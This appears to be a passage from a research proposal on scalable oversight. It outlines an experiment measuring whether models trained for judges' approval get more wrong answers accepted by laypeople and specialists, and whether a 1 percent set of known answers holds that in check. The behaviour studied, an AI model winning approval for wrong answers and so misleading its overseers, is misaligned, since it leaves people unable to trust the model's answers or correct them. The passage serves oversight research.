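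An experiment could measure how far judges can fall behind the models they judge. Researchers would choose questions that specialists have answered but most people can't easily check, such as what causes a fault in a large program. They would train weaker and stronger models to win the approval of different judges, including people with ten minutes per answer, specialists with a day, and people helped by a small AI model. Half of the groups would also have the correct answers to 1 percent of the questions, which was enough to keep accuracy from collapsing in the mathematics experiment by Rentschler and Roberts. The researchers would mainly compare the share of wrong answers that judges accept before and after training.

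If stronger models got a larger share of wrong answers past even the specialists who had a day to judge them, human judgment would need to nearly match the model's ability. If the share of wrong answers that judges accepted stayed flat wherever they had the 1 percent of known answers, a small outside check would be enough. The researchers would need judgments on about 300 wrong answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in that share from 20 to 30 percent.

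Questions with known answers may be easier to judge than the advice people most need help judging. The researchers should therefore include questions whose answers aren't known yet, such as which of two experimental designs will work, and have the judges decide before the results arrive.
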